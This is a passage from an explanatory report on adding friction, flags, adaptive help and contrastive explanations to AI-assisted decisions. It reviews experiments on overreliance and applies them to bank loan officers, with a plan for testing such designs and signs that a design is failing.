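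- The effects are averages over three forcing functions, although only the "wait" design imposed a 30-second delay.
- Friction works as well on flagged cases as on others. Flagged cases may be harder, in which case officers would correct fewer errors.
- Officers treat unflagged cases as they did before. They might instead take the lack of a flag as a sign that the recommendation is safe.
- Every mistake costs the same.

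The last assumption matters most for a bank. If missing an AI error does five times as much harm as losing a correct decision, adding friction to every case and adding it only to cases picked out by a good flag work equally well, before counting time. Measured in correct decisions, friction everywhere gains 5 × 19 − 45 = 50 and the good flag gains 5 × 11.4 − 7 = 50. If missed errors are even more harmful than that, friction everywhere prevents more harm, and the flag mainly saves time.

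A bank could also add friction only when the stakes are high, for instance by requiring staff to give their own answer before seeing the AI's on every loan above a certain amount. The amount is on the application form, so this rule doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty.

That is an advantage because an AI can be confidently wrong. If the system has not used the employer's letter, the letter can't lower its confidence, so the flag never appears. It would be better here to flag any file containing a document the system did not use. Similarly, Passi and colleagues warn that the confidence chatbots state in words is a poor guide to whether they are right.

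Flagging uncertain recommendations can also be unfair. Sargeant and colleagues point out that lenders often have less data on groups they have historically turned away, so models tend to be less certain about applicants from those groups. A single threshold would then flag these applicants more often and could subject them to slower, more burdensome reviews. This could be unlawful discrimination in the UK, even though the rule never mentions the group. Sargeant and colleagues consider flags legally safer than hiding uncertain recommendations, because the officer still has the AI's help.

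### Adapting support to the person

The right amount of friction may also depend on who is using the system. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had a computer learn which kind of help to give. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, with one of four kinds of help:

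- none
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation and explanation that appeared only if they clicked for them

The researchers first gave 142 people randomly varied help on 24 questions each. They sorted the results into 64 situations, defined by the person's Need for Cognition, their knowledge of the task, the type of question, their record on that type and whether the AI was right. They then used these results to train a policy, a rule for choosing which help to give in each situation.

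The method, Q-learning, can account for later rewards, but the version designed for accuracy ignored them and learned only which kind of help had produced the most right answers in each situation. It had an average of about 13 decisions to learn from for each combination of the 64 situations and four kinds of help, so some of its choices of help were probably due to chance.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants still made significantly more correct decisions with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, participants who enjoy thinking were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI alone.

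However, the policy had information about whether the AI was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It gained accuracy mostly by withholding help when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two options, a system with that information could have been right every time by switching to the other option whenever its recommendation was wrong. The result shows what support could achieve by detecting the AI's errors perfectly, so a real system would do worse.

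Personalizing the policy also seems to have mattered little for accuracy, since the best kinds of help did not differ significantly between people with high and low Need for Cognition. They did differ when the researchers trained a policy to improve learning instead. People with low Need for Cognition learned significantly more with that policy than with the accuracy policy in the first experiment, but not in the second.

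Adaptive support did not make the system less popular. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking trusted the accuracy policy significantly more than the standard recommendation and explanation. This makes sense, because people notice fewer mistakes when a system withholds its wrong answers. In the second experiment, neither trust nor enjoyment differed significantly between designs.

In the experiments, when help was available on request, people with high Need for Cognition asked for it 52% of the time and those with low Need for Cognition only 21%. With an on-demand design, the second group therefore misses most of the AI's good advice as well as its mistakes.

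Designers can also add an extra step only for people who know a subject better than the AI. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 people answer 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that showed an AI's answer. In one group, people who had outscored the AI on a subject in a short quiz had to click again to confirm that they wanted to see its answers on that subject. The confirmation screen also compared their estimated score with the AI's.

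People in this group looked at the AI's answer significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had to click twice. They may have concluded that the AI was weak in general, since they tended to rate it lower in all four subjects. Similarly, if a bank adds friction to AI advice on business loans, its officers could start ignoring good advice on mortgages.

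This experiment measured how often people viewed the AI's answer, but not how often they accepted a wrong one or how much they liked the design. The quiz also had only five questions per subject, so it probably mismeasured some people's knowledge.

### Explanations that address the reviewer's likely answer

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing the AI's recommendation over a particular alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built explanations in which the alternative was the answer a person was likely to give. For example, a loan officer who tends to refuse anyone with a short job history might read why this applicant's savings make up for it.

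The system worked in four steps:

1. One model picked the AI's recommendation.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of people working without AI, predicted a likely human answer.
3. The system scored both answers on each relevant factor and kept only the factors on which they differed.
4. A language model turned those differences into a short explanation.

The experiment's final sample was 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They answered 14 questions with help from an AI that was right 71% of the time, then five more without it. Some saw the AI's answer contrasted with a predicted answer, while others answered first and saw the AI's answer contrasted with their own.

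| Measure | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrast with likely answer | Contrast with own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the main task | 31% | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong recommendations | n/a | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| Right answers alone, afterwards | 32% | 39% | 47% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely answer than from ordinary explanations, though the gain was less than half a question out of five. They also felt they had more choice in their decisions, and they found the task about as enjoyable and as demanding. This design is a rare case of improving an important result without lowering ratings, though that result was learning rather than accepting fewer of the AI's errors.

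The experiment's choice of alternatives may explain why overreliance didn't fall. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was wrong too, and usually less tempting, so the explanation compared two bad answers and made the AI's look better. In a loan decision, the alternative to a wrong recommendation would be the right one, but the explanation would give reasons against it. It would also leave out the employer's letter, because it would use only factors the system had considered.

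Answering first did not reduce overreliance either, though it had in the 2021 experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why the AI's answer is better than the person's own may be especially persuasive. People who saw this kind of explanation also felt less competent and less connected to the AI than those who saw ordinary explanations. The researchers assigned the designs at random, so this is better evidence of a downside for users than the 2021 correlations. A bank that makes officers answer first should probably not follow their answer with a critique of it.

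### Telling users why a step exists

Officers who know the reason for a delay may resent it less and use the time better. Explaining the delay is easy to try, but there is little evidence that it helps. Collins and colleagues tested a second click that came with a message explaining that the user had done better than the AI on that subject. But no group had to click twice without the message, so the experiment can't show whether the message or the extra click changed people's behaviour.

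In the 2021 "wait" design, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, although Buçinca and colleagues had prepared the simulated AI's answers in advance. To participants, the pause would have looked like slow software rather than a chance to think. The design's ratings are therefore little evidence of how people would feel about a delay with an honest explanation.

A bank could test whether explaining a wait helps by giving three groups of officers the same 30-second wait. The first group would see no reason, the second a general one, such as "Please take time to review the file", and the third a specific one, such as "The system did not use the letter on the last page". The specific message might help most, but it also shows officers where to look. If only the third group improved, the bank should attribute the improvement to that information and could probably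 remove the wait.

### Testing a design

Suppose the bank wants to try friction on flagged loans. It could run the test on past applications with known outcomes, so that no customer is affected:

1. **Form the groups.** Assign officers at random to work with no AI, with an ordinary explanation interface or with the new design. A fourth group could get the same amount of friction on randomly chosen cases, to show whether the flag is useful.
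2. **Score error cases and correct cases separately.** The test can then include extra AI errors, and the bank can weight the two scores by how often the AI is wrong in practice. Too many errors would make officers unusually suspicious.
3. **Collect ratings separately.** Ask about liking, effort, frustration and whether the extra step seemed useful, and don't combine the answers with accuracy. In the contrastive experiment, people who felt more connected to the AI accepted more of its wrong answers (a correlation of 0.22).
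4. **Break the results down by type of user.** Compare new and experienced officers, and people with high and low Need for Cognition. Also check whether some groups of applicants are flagged more often.
5. **Repeat the test after several weeks of normal use.** By then the design is no longer new, and officers have had time to find ways round it.

The group without AI shows how many errors officers would catch by themselves, and the group with the ordinary interface provides a baseline for measuring what friction adds. Without both groups, a bank might attribute the officers' existing skill to friction, or keep a design that makes them catch fewer errors than they would alone.

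Averages can hide opposite effects. In the second experiment on adaptive support, people with low Need for Cognition learned more from explanations without recommendations, but also accepted more of the AI's errors. When comparing groups, the bank should test directly whether the design's effect differs between them.

The harm from friction is harder to detect than the benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 64% to 48%, as in 2021, a test needs about 147 decisions on error cases per group. For the same chance of detecting a fall in accuracy on correct cases from 72% to 67%, it needs about 1,330 decisions on correct cases per group. Both figures assume independent decisions, but decisions by the same officer tend to be similar, so the real numbers would be higher. Having each officer try both designs would bring them down. A small trial could easily find the benefit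 but miss the harm, making friction look better than it is.

Published experiments may also overstate the benefits of friction by leaving out careless users. The contrastive experiment excluded people whose median answer time was under four seconds, along with others who seemed distracted or confused, leaving 628 of 800 participants. This is reasonable for studying how an explanation works, but the bank can't drop the officers who click through, so it should include them in its results.

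After launch, several signs would suggest that the design is failing:

- **Instant clicks:** officers enter a first answer faster than anyone could read the file, or click as soon as a delay ends. Speed alone isn't proof, because an experienced officer may need only seconds for an easy file. The bank should worry if the fast answers are also the ones that miss errors.
- **Padded answers:** officers type meaningless text into a required box, paste the same reason into every file or always enter "approve" first.
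- **Borrowed answers:** officers get their "own" first answer from another AI. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 participants for using outside tools, despite telling them not to.
- **Falling use:** officers stop opening the recommendation, or move their work to a system without the extra step.

Falling use is the hardest to interpret because officers who open the AI less often may be relying on it more sensibly, or they may have given up on a useful tool because it became tiresome. The bank can tell which by checking their accuracy on the cases where the AI was right. If that has dropped, the design is causing officers to miss good advice, even if they are accepting fewer wrong recommendations.
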